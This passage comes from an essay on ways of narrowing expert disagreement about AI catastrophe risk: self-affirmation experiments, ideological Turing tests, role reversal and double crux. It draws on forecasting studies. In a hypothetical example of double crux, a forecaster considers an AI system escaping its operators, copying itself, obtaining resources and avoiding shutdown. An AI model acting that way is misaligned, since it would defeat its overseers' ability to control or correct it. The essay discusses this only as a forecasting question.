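In *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007) tested whether the effect of self-affirmation depends on what people are thinking about when they meet the opposing view. Some participants wrote about living up to a value, and others about failing to live up to one or letting someone down. The researchers then prompted some to think about standing up for their beliefs, prompted others to think about being rational or about compromise, and gave others no prompt.

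Forty-three patriotic students rated a report that partly blamed American foreign policy for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Thirty-five students who supported abortion rights negotiated a restrictive abortion law with a supposed opponent, who was working for the researchers. Another 39 only imagined the same negotiation and wrote down which restrictions they would accept.

| Task and measure | What participants had in mind | Wrote about a success | Wrote about a failure |
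|---|---|---|---|
| Report (openness, 1 to 9) | Standing up for beliefs | 6.40 | 5.22 |
| Report (openness, 1 to 9) | Being rational | 5.70 | 5.96 |
| Negotiation (concessions) | Their true beliefs | 7.43 | 3.94 |
| Negotiation (concessions) | No prompt | 4.45 | 5.56 |
| Imagined negotiation (restrictions accepted) | Standing up for beliefs | 10.23 | 8.05 |
| Imagined negotiation (restrictions accepted) | Finding a compromise | 7.91 | 11.11 |

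When students were thinking about their convictions, affirmed students were more open and conceded more, though the difference in the imagined negotiation was not significant on the usual test (p = 0.10). Affirmation made no significant difference when students were thinking about being rational. When they had just read that good negotiators compromise, affirmed students conceded less. Cohen and colleagues propose that affirmation weakens the influence of whichever identity people have in mind, making a loyal partisan less stubborn and an agreeable negotiator less accommodating.

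If they are right, affirmation weakens both pressures on a reported forecast. Ruth, whose belief had fallen to 15%, and Tom, who still believed 25%, both reported about 20%. If affirmation halved the weight each of them puts on consistency and on pleasing the skeptic, Ruth would report about 18% and Tom about 22%. Both reports would be closer to what they believe, but the average would barely change, so comparing averages would miss the effect, as it would with anonymity.

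But the 2007 experiments are weak support for this idea. They had about ten people in each condition. They also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether writing about a success made people more open-minded or writing about a failure made them less so.

### Larger political studies

Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, combined the writing exercise with plain facts. In October 2008 they asked 1,000 Americans whether insurgent attacks in Iraq had risen or fallen after the United States sent more troops. Attacks had fallen sharply, which was awkward for people who wanted to bring the troops home. They randomly assigned half the sample to do the writing exercise and, separately, half to see a graph of the decline.

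Among supporters of withdrawal, the graph and the self-affirmation exercise each made answers more accurate on its own, but people who had both did no better than people who had only one. Across three experiments, graphs reliably reduced false beliefs, but affirmation did not consistently make people more willing to accept a correction.

People who saw no graph improved even though they had learned nothing new about Iraq. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that some of them already half knew the answer and found it uncomfortable to admit. If so, the exercise changed what they reported more than what they believed. It might similarly help an expert admit to having already changed their mind. However, Nyhan and Reifler couldn't rule out that the exercise had the same effect on supporters and opponents of withdrawal, so discomfort may not be the explanation.

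*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, is the broadest test. It pools 11 experiments by eight research teams, and each experiment had between 130 and about 3,800 participants. The teams looked for effects on belief in conspiracy theories, views on climate change, hostility toward the other party and trust in news stories. None of the experiments produced results that fit the theory.

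The theory predicts that affirmation mostly affects people who feel threatened, so Lyons and colleagues estimated how much more it affected them than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled difference was −0.019, with a confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083. That interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, and the pooled estimate combines very different outcomes. The largest experiment gave a more precise estimate. In it, the exercise's effect on belief in conservative conspiracy theories differed between Republicans and Democrats by only 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03). Of the 23 intervals that Lyons and colleagues list for separate outcomes, one clearly excludes zero, which is about as many as would be expected by chance.

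Lyons and colleagues' collection may also overrepresent failures, because they asked other researchers for unpublished experiments, and experiments that fail are more likely to go unpublished. Their 11 experiments include Nyhan and Reifler's three, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the early studies were too small. Lyons and colleagues list 13 earlier political experiments with positive results. Together they had 2,145 participants, fewer than the largest of the new experiments. Most of the 13 also reported an effect only in a particular subgroup or combination of conditions. Detecting a difference in effect between two groups requires about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

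Small experiments produce a mix of large, absent and reversed effects by chance, and journals tend to publish the large ones. Three of the listed experiments, all on approval of Barack Obama, have p-values of 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043. If the true effect were just large enough to produce p-values like these, each experiment would miss the 0.05 significance threshold about half the time, and all three would reach it only about one time in eight.

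But defenders of the theory can point to differences in method. Five of the eight teams gave people no opposing message, so many participants may not have felt threatened. Lyons and colleagues reply that asking strong partisans about the other party can be enough to threaten them, and the teams that did use messages got similar results. Most of the later experiments also left out the reminders of conviction that seemed to matter in 2007.

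The exercise was also sometimes shorter. Cohen and colleagues' students had up to 13 minutes, while participants in the largest online experiment could move on after 30 seconds. Researchers rarely check whether the writing has made people feel more secure, because asking could itself work as an affirmation. So when an experiment finds no effect, they can't tell whether the theory is wrong or participants wrote too hastily for the exercise to work.

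Health research is a closer parallel for experts whose own work is under discussion, because health messages concern the reader's own behavior. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) note that health warnings are often least persuasive to the people they concern most. According to Cohen and colleagues' 2007 summary of the 2000 experiments, affirmation made only those people more accepting of the warnings. But Lyons and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the exercise did not increase intention to vaccinate among parents with negative views of vaccines, and may have reduced it.

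### Ratings, concessions and beliefs

Few of the positive results would do well on the checklist for telling a changed belief from a polite answer. The sealed-envelope experiment provides the clearest evidence because it measured opinions directly and in private. The favorable ratings in the first death penalty experiment show openness to a report, which may not lead to a new opinion. In the abortion negotiation, students read that a failed negotiation would probably lead to an even stricter law, then signed a form stating what they would settle for. A student could therefore accept several restrictions without coming to think that any of them was a good idea.

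In both 2000 and 2007, Cohen and colleagues asked for answers only within the same session. In 2007 they argued that the effects might last, because affirmed students had more balanced thoughts about the report and because affirmation had produced lasting improvements in school performance. But grades are a very different outcome from beliefs, and Lyons and colleagues cite large replications in which the effects in schools also looked fragile. Without a later private answer, nobody can tell whether affirmed students had internalized the new view or had only been receptive for half an hour.

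### Using the exercise with AI experts

None of these experiments tested professional forecasters or people who work on AI, and there are reasons to expect these groups to respond differently. For experts, the part of their self-image under threat is probably their work. Bengio, for example, had to question the value of his own research. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs* concludes from earlier studies that affirmation doesn't reduce a threat when people affirm a value that matters less to them than the threatened one.

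A student with a strong view on the death penalty can easily think of something more important. A researcher who changed careers to work on AI safety may find that harder. Many of their friendships may also have come from that work, so writing about those friends could remind them of what they stand to lose. Organizers would also have to leave values such as "protecting future generations" off the list, as Cohen and colleagues did with religion in the death penalty experiment.

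Superforecasters may need the exercise less. They presumably think about being rational whenever they make a forecast, and affirmation made no significant difference to students who were thinking about being rational. The concerned participants in the 2023 study, whom others had recommended partly for their ability to present the concerned view, look more like the students who were thinking about their convictions. If the 2007 results hold, giving both groups the exercise might lower the concerned group's forecasts and leave the skeptics' unchanged. The skeptics would then seem to have had the better arguments, when the format had only affected one side more.

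Experts might also guess the purpose of the exercise. Cohen and colleagues disguised theirs as a memory test because people resist more when they know someone is trying to persuade them. They also discarded the data of the few students who became suspicious, so their results don't show how the exercise affects people who guess its purpose. Specialists in AI risk would be hard to fool, since a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, described the early experiments under the title *Review of studies says you can decrease motivated cognition through self-affirmation*.

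A less artificial version might ask participants to introduce themselves by writing about something they care about outside work. Cohen and colleagues point out that dialogues between hostile groups in the Middle East and Northern Ireland often begin with personal stories. But introductions also help people like one another, which would increase the pressure to be polite. Organizers could avoid this by keeping the writing private.

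A more serious worry is that affirmation could make people accept bad arguments. The students in the death penalty experiments shifted their views toward reports that the researchers had made up. Supporters and opponents read opposite findings, so at least one side must have moved in the wrong direction, and greater openness made that error larger. *Affirmed yet unaware* (2009) mentions research in which affirmation led people to process information less deeply.

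Other results are more reassuring about whether self-affirmation weakens people's judgment. In the 2007 experiment on foreign policy, affirmed students said they had read the report just as carefully as the others and listed as many thoughts about it. In the abortion debate, affirmed participants became harder to impress. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* tested this more directly by showing people both strong and weak arguments. The exercise didn't change how persuasive they found either kind. However, even people who hadn't done the exercise rated the strong arguments only slightly higher (the averages for everyone were 3.78 and 3.51), so the experiment could hardly have detected a loss of judgment. Arguments about AI in 2100 are at least as hard to grade, and an expert who becomes less critical of them can't look up the answer afterwards.

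The exercise would be easy to test. Organizers could randomly assign experts to write about their most important value or about their meals, show everyone the same opposing rationale, and collect private forecasts that day and again a month later. Finding enough experts would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the sealed-envelope experiment, organizers would need about 155 people, nearly as many as took part in the 2022 tournament. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need almost 800.

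## Experiments on stating the other side's case

In an ideological Turing test, people argue for a view they oppose and try to pass as someone who holds it. Members of the public do this fairly well, at least in short written tests. But researchers have found much less evidence that taking the test changes anyone's mind, and one set of experiments suggests that imitating an opponent may be a poor way to learn from them.

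### The test Caplan proposed

In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a 2011 post for the economics website Econlib. The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain conservative views accurately but conservatives can't do the same for liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to test this by joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

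The judges have to come from the camp the imitator is pretending to belong to. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. The judges also mustn't know who wrote what. People signed the early attempts they posted in another Econlib (2011) thread, and a reader complained that knowing the writers' real politics would bias everyone's verdict.

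With six people in the room, voters who guessed at random would pick the imitator about 17% of the time. A written test with many imitators has to measure both how often judges accept imitators as real and how often they accept people who really hold the view. Suppose ten AI skeptics each write a rationale for a 25% forecast of catastrophe, and ten concerned researchers do the same. Concerned judges who don't know the authors make 100 judgments of the imitations and 100 of the real rationales, and they accept the imitations 54 times. If they also accept the real rationales 54 times, they can't tell the two apart and the skeptics have passed. If they accept the real rationales 90 times, they are right in (90 + 46) / 200, or 68%, of cases, and the skeptics have done rather badly even though their acceptance rate is still 54%.

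Psychologists often measure this difference with a statistic called d-prime, which converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. D-prime would be 0 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

Real believers sometimes fail too, so the second rate matters. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist David Friedman recalled defending the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater to a stranger at Harvard in 1964. The stranger could not answer his arguments and eventually asked whether he was defending Goldwater as a joke.

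### Summaries, perspective-taking and Rapoport's rule

Summarizing the other side's view openly is easier than passing an ideological Turing test, in which judges try to pick the summary out from among real statements of their own view. When a skeptic tells a concerned researcher "you think AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal," the researcher knows that a skeptic is speaking, and so may forgive a clumsy phrase or take offense at a fair one.

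In perspective-taking, a person imagines how things look to someone else. Often nobody checks the result, so a skeptic could imagine being a worried safety researcher, get it wrong and never find out.

Under Rapoport's rule, named after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, your opponent judges how well you have restated their position. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, quoted in *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025), you restate it so well that they reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The rule rewards people for improving on the original. In an ideological Turing test, an improvement could give the imitator away, because real believers often have ordinary reasons.

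The rule also makes it harder to tell whether a forecast reflects belief or politeness. A skeptic whom a concerned researcher has just thanked may feel awkward reporting a forecast far from the researcher's. In the model of a reported forecast, this raises μ, the weight on pleasing a partner. In a blind test, the judges are strangers who never learn who wrote what, so politeness toward an opponent is a less likely reason for any later change in the skeptic's forecast.

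### Why imitation might help, and what it could cost

Stating the other side's case lets a safety researcher explore the argument for low risk without seeming to switch sides, but it may also persuade the researcher. Psychologists have proposed that people who argue against their own position move toward what they said because they dislike having said something they don't believe. Another possible explanation is that people who have agreed to defend a view read the evidence for it more favorably than usual.

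In the debates with GPT-4, people tended to become more attached to whichever side the researchers had assigned them. This is a mixed result for forecasting, because a skeptic who raises their forecast after pretending for an hour to hold a higher one may be responding more to the role than to the arguments.

The opponent may also become less defensive. Concerned researchers who see that a skeptic understands them don't have to keep restating their case, and may find it easier to admit that part of it is weak. Brand and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people thought less badly of their opponents after reading the opponents' reasons. But that experiment tested the effect of understanding an opponent, and being understood might not have the same effect.

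Stating the other side's case has social costs of its own. *Performance evaluation as a determinant of willingness to defend a counterattitudinal position* (1975) tested whether people would agree to argue the opposing side in a coming debate, and found that those who represented a group were less willing. The researchers suggested that this might be largely because others would evaluate their performance. The concerned participants in the 2023 study were in a similar position because they were hand-picked advocates.

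One reader doubted that a dozen prominent academics would agree to take Caplan's test. They would have to answer questions without relying on their reputations, and the real believers could be voted fakes. A safety researcher might find it more embarrassing to be judged an impostor by other safety researchers than to revise a forecast. Organizers could avoid this by publishing only group results and telling each participant their own score privately.

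### How well people imitate their opponents

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports the experiment closest to Caplan's proposal. In 2019 Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because." They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to lie. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people each read 16 statements, guessed which were real, and could earn up to $4 for correct answers.

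Readers did no better than chance at telling genuine statements from imitations, even when the statements supposedly came from their own party. They accepted too many as genuine, and their confidence in a guess was unrelated to whether it was right. Writers couldn't predict how convincing their own statements would be. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did, so people can evidently learn what their opponents say without being drawn toward them.

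Although the readers failed to tell the fake statements from the real ones, a statistical model sorted them correctly about 70% of the time, and a later version did better. Specialists in AI risk, who know their own side's arguments in detail, might also notice differences that ordinary party supporters miss.

Unlike Caplan's judges, the readers also couldn't ask questions. One commenter objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that writing a paragraph is hardly different. A skeptic who has read a few essays on AI risk could probably write 100 convincing words about why AI might kill everyone, but they might have more trouble explaining why their supposed forecast is 25% rather than 90%, or which objection worries them most. The topic also matters. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

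Brand and colleagues instead tested whether people would agree with an opponent's imitation of their reasons. They recruited 600 British participants from both sides of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) without knowing which side the writers were on. An imitation passed if people who held the view rated it at least as highly as the average reason from their own side, rounded to the nearest point. All the ratings below come from people who held the view in question.

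| View | Average rating of real holders' reasons | Average rating of opponents' imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Not being vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

The imitations were nearly as popular as the real reasons on veganism and Brexit, and somewhat less popular on vaccines. The pass rates are harder to interpret, because many of the real reasons must also have received below-average ratings. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the rates show a surprising success or failure.

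Vegans' imitations of non-vegans' reasons show why the comparison with real believers matters. Only 32% passed when Brand and colleagues required raters to "agree" or "strongly agree." But non-vegans gave their own side's real reasons an average rating of only 4.49, which rounds down to 4, the neutral midpoint. By that standard, an imitation passed if non-vegans rated it neutral or higher.

Agreement is also a poor guide to whether an imitation would fool anyone. Non-vegans agreed slightly more with reasons for being vegan (4.55) than with reasons for not being vegan. People can agree with a reason they would never give as their own.

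Brand and colleagues also edited the imitations before anyone rated them, changing "they" to "I" and cutting insults. One participant had called vaccine opponents "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, and raters saw only the claim about becoming magnetic. The edits suited a study of whether people know their opponents' reasons, but in a live test the contempt would have revealed that the writer was imitating the other side.

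People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. In the Brexit group, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, but the difference shrank to 58% against 56% when passing was judged by comparison with real believers. People who are already charitable toward their opponents may also try harder to imagine good reasons for their views.

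Participants who said they often discussed the issue with opponents were no more likely to pass. This is discouraging for organizers who hope a series of video calls will be enough for people to understand one another, although the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how often they had these discussions. Brand and colleagues didn't measure whether imitating an opponent changed participants' own positions.

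### Swapping sides and changing one's mind

Role reversal, in which opponents argue each other's positions, is a much older method. Muney and Deutsch (1968), in *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints*, and the psychologist David Johnson, in work that began in 1967, studied its effects on people's attitudes and on how conflicts are resolved. (This is the same Morton Deutsch who had students judge the length of lines.)

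Johnson found that role reversal helped people understand the opposing position. This understanding made agreement easier when the two positions were compatible, but could make it harder when they weren't, because people saw more clearly how far apart they were. A skeptic and a concerned researcher who swap sides might discover that both want independent tests of new AI systems. But the skeptic might also discover that the researcher wants companies to stop building more capable systems altogether, which is a stronger position than the skeptic had assumed.

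In a 2015 study of perspective-taking, Tuller and colleagues reported that people's attitudes could become less extreme after both meeting someone who disagreed with them and writing from that person's point of view. The meeting may have mattered as much as the writing, and participants may have softened their stated attitudes out of politeness to the person they met.

In three preregistered experiments published in 2019, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker asked people to write arguments for a position they opposed, a task that often makes people more open to the position. Those told to write from the perspective of someone who held the position were less receptive to it, and changed their attitudes less, than those who simply wrote arguments.

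Catapano and her colleagues explain this by the kind of argument people produce. Someone who imagines an opponent tends to write reasons that fit the opponent's values but don't appeal to the writer. The effect was weaker when people imagined an opponent whose general values resembled their own. A safety researcher who pictures a typical skeptic as a technology investor might write that regulation would hold back growth, without being persuaded by it. If the same researcher looked for good arguments that the risk is low, they might write that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill every person, which they may find harder to dismiss.

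The ideological Turing test rewards people for giving the reasons an opponent would give. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what the other side might say rather than what its best argument was. That question suits a test of understanding, but it may be the wrong one for changing minds. Organizers could have participants first imitate a typical opponent and then write the opposing argument they themselves find hardest to answer.

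None of these experiments involved experts defending a published forecast. Experts might do better than Catapano and her colleagues' participants, because skeptics and concerned researchers both want humanity to survive and disagree mostly about what will happen. But experts have probably heard the opposing arguments and may have answers ready.

### How well the two camps on AI risk understood each other

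After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute and one of its researchers, Avital Morris, announced plans for a stricter kind of debate. Each side would have to show that it understood an argument before rebutting it, for instance by passing an ideological Turing test, and the other side would have to show that it understood the rebuttal before replying. They also suggested a contest in which two teams of forecasters would each predict how the other ranks various policies.

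The policy contest would be easier to judge than an imitation because organizers could calculate the score. If a team predicted the other side's ranking of five policies and swapped only two neighboring ones, the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings would be 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Teams also wouldn't need acting talent or a familiar writing style.

The 2023 study used open summaries instead, first on the video calls and then in a final survey, where participants listed the three arguments they considered best on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings, compared them, and concluded that each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

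The lists mostly match. Both groups knew that skeptics think extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for high risk is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably bring dangerous AI under control. Both also knew that concerned participants point to rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the right goals, and commercial pressure to neglect safety.

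The skeptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, and that there is little reason to think AIs would want to harm large numbers of people. The concerned group's summary has no heading for either argument, although a few individual answers came close to the first by doubting that the economy could grow fast enough. The omission is significant because the two groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were about 400 years apart.

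The skeptics missed the argument that survival would require many things to go right. They were far more likely than the concerned group to list the argument that we should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. A skeptic trying to pass as a concerned researcher might therefore write that even a small risk of extinction is unacceptable. A judge who puts the risk at 25% might find that suspicious, since someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely doesn't need to argue from small probabilities.

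Vocabulary could also reveal which side a writer was on. One skeptic wrote about "super-sentient" AI when arguing for either side. Concerned participants wrote about alignment and instrumental convergence, and their arguments don't depend on whether an AI is sentient. Another skeptic adopted the concerned group's voice thoroughly enough to complain about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness." Only a panel of concerned judges could say whether that was a good imitation or a caricature.

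The survey falls well short of a blind test. The researchers, rather than members of the other camp, judged whether the summaries were good, and they knew which side had written each answer. They also compared groups rather than individuals, so one well-informed skeptic could supply an argument that the other ten had never understood. Participants only had to name arguments, not answer questions about them.

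A person can know an opponent's argument and still misjudge how much the opponent relies on it. Concerned participants knew that skeptics think killing everyone is hard. If that were the skeptics' main reason for optimism, skeptics should have thought AI was much more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. The median skeptic's forecast that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was higher than the one for existential catastrophe, but still only 1%. The median concerned participant's forecast was 32%. Organizers could test this kind of understanding by having each side predict the other's forecasts on several related questions.

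Rosenberg and colleagues didn't directly ask participants whether they felt understood, but some volunteered that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument may go deeper than being able to summarize it, and may take longer. They count the summaries as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, which seems about right.

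The organizers could have run a proper blind test. Each participant could have written one rationale for their own view and one for the other side's, to be mixed together for judging. The judges would have needed to be outsiders from each camp, because after eight weeks the participants might have recognized one another's writing. With 11 people on each side and ten judges per rationale, the test would have produced 110 judgments of each kind, enough to detect a large difference between real and imitated rationales but not a small one.

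### Understanding a view without moving toward it

Caplan thought the test could also help show which views are true. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if almost everyone who can explain it ends up agreeing. By this rule, the 2023 study is evidence against both sides, since each could explain much of the other's case and neither was persuaded. The rule is also hard to apply fairly, because people who were persuaded long ago now belong to the other camp. A concerned participant who used to be a skeptic would count as a believer in the concerned view, although they are the kind of convert Caplan had in mind.

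The scientists surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* often kept their theory but gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One wrote that "each theory has evolved a bit."

A score for how well an expert imitates an opponent can't replace the expert's own forecast. An expert who believes the risk is 25% could learn to write a flawless rationale for 1% without changing that belief. Another could lower their estimate to 15% after hearing one good argument and still fail to sound like a skeptic. To find out whether imitation changes beliefs, organizers would have to randomly assign some experts to imitate an opponent, some to write the opposing argument they find strongest, and others only to read the opponent's rationale. They would also have to collect private forecasts from all three groups, immediately afterward and again some weeks later.

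The test would be useful even if nobody's forecast moved. If people fail it, another conversation might help, since they still have something to learn from the other side. If both sides pass and remain far apart, repeating the same arguments is unlikely to help, and the organizers would do better to look for evidence that neither side has seen.

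## Double crux and agreeing in advance what would change your mind

Two people who understand each other's arguments and still disagree need evidence that would matter to both of them. Double crux is a way to look for that evidence, and its teachers claim it also makes conceding easier. The support for that claim is mostly personal experience. The 2023 study on AI risk calculated how much each proposed crux would change people's forecasts. Even its best shared crux would have narrowed the gap between the camps only slightly.

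### The method, step by step

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, explains double crux with an argument about school uniforms. One person wants students to wear them and the other doesn't. They look for a second claim, such as that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. This claim is a double crux if they disagree about it too, the supporter would change their mind about uniforms if they learned it was false, and the opponent would change theirs if they learned it was true.

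The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. Two different probabilities for the same event are enough.
2. Make it specific by defining the terms, choosing a test case and using numbers where possible.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists their own before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists.
4. Imagine the crux settled each way, and check whether you would really change your mind.
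5. Repeat, using the crux as the new disagreement, until you reach something you can investigate.

Suppose Ruth, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, tries this with Anil, a skeptic who puts it at 1%. Ruth's list begins with researchers finding a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Anil says this wouldn't change his forecast, because he doesn't expect dangerous systems this century. His list begins with an AI trying to escape from the people who run it. "I expect that within a few years," says Ruth. "If it hadn't happened by 2030, I'd think I had misunderstood something."

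They now have a candidate, but it's vague. Ruth asks whether a laboratory demonstration would count. Anil pictures one and realizes he wouldn't worry if the researchers had told the system to escape. They settle on whether, by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator will conclude that a leading AI system can copy itself, obtain the resources to keep running and avoid being shut down. Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance of this. She would raise her forecast to 34% if it happened and lower it to 19% if it didn't. Anil thinks there is a 5% chance. He would raise his forecast to 10% if it happened and lower it to about 0.5% if it didn't.

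Neither has changed their forecast yet. CFAR counts finding the crux as progress because the partners now agree on what the answer would mean. But Ruth and Anil, who are 24 percentage points apart now, would still be 24 points apart if the answer were yes and 18.5 points apart if it were no. Settling the crux settles the argument in the uniforms example, but when people disagree about probabilities, it usually just changes both people's estimates without bringing them into agreement.

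### Conceding to a fact

According to CFAR, people in an ordinary argument guess at the weak points in an opponent's beliefs and have an incentive to hide their own. Saying what would change your mind helps the other side, but in a double crux conversation both partners do it, so neither is more exposed than the other. If an evaluator later publishes the finding and Anil changes his estimate to 10%, he only has to say that they now know the answer to a question they chose together, not that Ruth argued better.

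This reduces the social cost of losing to a rival but doesn't eliminate it. Anil gave the event only a 5% chance and Ruth gave it 40%, so she could still gloat that she had been closer if she wanted to. The method also does little to prevent criticism from a person's own side. Ruth's colleagues weren't in the room when she agreed to the question, and may think she conceded too much.

Double crux also depends on some of the goodwill it is supposed to create. CFAR writes that partners need to feel "emotionally and socially safe" with each other, and hopes that a little openness at the start will produce more. It warns that an angry opponent will hear a request to discuss "underlying reasons" as a trap. Two famous experts who dislike each other would therefore be poor candidates, although they have the most to gain from a less embarrassing way to concede.

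If the partners are friendly, Anil might instead agree that a question is a crux because Ruth seems pleased to have found one. The fourth step is meant to catch this, but sincere people can still be wrong about themselves, as several concerned participants were about the effect of new policies.

### Teachers, critics and the missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to double crux or to ordinary discussion. CFAR ends its explanation by asking readers for "anecdotal data" from their own attempts. In *Double Crux*, the version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels the technique "Preliminary/tentative". A defender in the online discussion *How much will you bet that there aren’t better strategies for resolving disagreement?* calls it "the best all-around bet", citing their own experience and CFAR's. People who teach a method see the conversations of those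 who chose to learn it, and those learners may be unusually willing to change their minds.

Dan, a CFAR teacher, gives six examples of disagreements that suit double crux and advises readers to keep such cases in mind rather than apply the method to disagreement in general.

A fair experiment would also need more than one comparison group. Perhaps double crux works mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win, in which case any shared task might work equally well. Researchers could assign some pairs to double crux, some to an ordinary debate and some to writing a joint summary of the evidence, then collect private forecasts a month later.

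Gregory Lewis, a British doctor and researcher, made the best-known criticism in a 2017 post on LessWrong. He argued that thoughtful people's beliefs usually rest on many considerations of modest weight, so few people have a single crux and two opponents rarely share one. Suppose several independent reasons support Ruth's forecast, and each multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. Giving up one would lower her forecast from 25% to 18%, and giving up two would lower it to 13%. No single reason is decisive, and looking for one that is might lead her to exaggerate the importance of whichever is easiest to state.

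As a partial answer, CFAR suggests that people who have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds, say so and continue in whatever way seems best. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what distinguishes double crux from a careful discussion.

Double crux may also lead two people back to a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Sabien mentions Aumann's agreement theorem as one of the ideas behind the technique. The theorem shows, roughly, that two rational people who start with the same assumptions can't knowingly keep assigning different probabilities to the same claim. But skeptics and concerned participants start with different assumptions, including about how far to trust theoretical arguments. They could follow every step correctly and find that their crux is whether long theoretical arguments work, which no experiment by 2030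 will settle.

### Two public exchanges between AI experts

Published debates show how hard it is to find a shared crux, even when the participants are looking for one. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, published written conversations between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. They discussed how hard it would be to make very capable systems safe, and whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their time looking for a near-term event that their theories predicted differently.

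Eventually they gave different probabilities for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky's was higher, so the gold-medal results of July 2025 favored him. But if one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 20%, its occurrence favors the second by only a factor of two. The medal also tested views about the pace of AI progress, and a person could change their view on that and still think catastrophe unlikely. For the medal to be a crux about catastrophe, each would have had to say beforehand how much it would change their forecast of catastrophe.

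In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, published an article in *Asterisk* magazine with two critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The article listed points on which all five agreed, including that developers should be more transparent and that an AI able to do almost anything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

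A joint list lets each side acknowledge common ground without appearing to surrender, which makes it attractive to people with reputations to protect. But it is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the writers may have agreed on these points all along. They can also agree on what would follow if such an AI arrived soon without agreeing on how likely that is.

### How much would an answer change one person's forecast?

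Rosenberg and colleagues measured cruxes instead of judging conversations. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and allotted about an hour each to four questions, some of which were versions of the quick ones. For every question, participants forecast the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

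The organizers then calculated a value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Let *u* be their current forecast of catastrophe, *c* the chance that the crux comes true, *u*₁ their forecast if it does and *u*₀ their forecast if it doesn't. The formula is

VOI = c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u)

where K measures the distance between two probabilities:

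K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 10. If a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the distance is how much better someone who believes *p* expects to score by reporting *p* instead of *q*. The organizers used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

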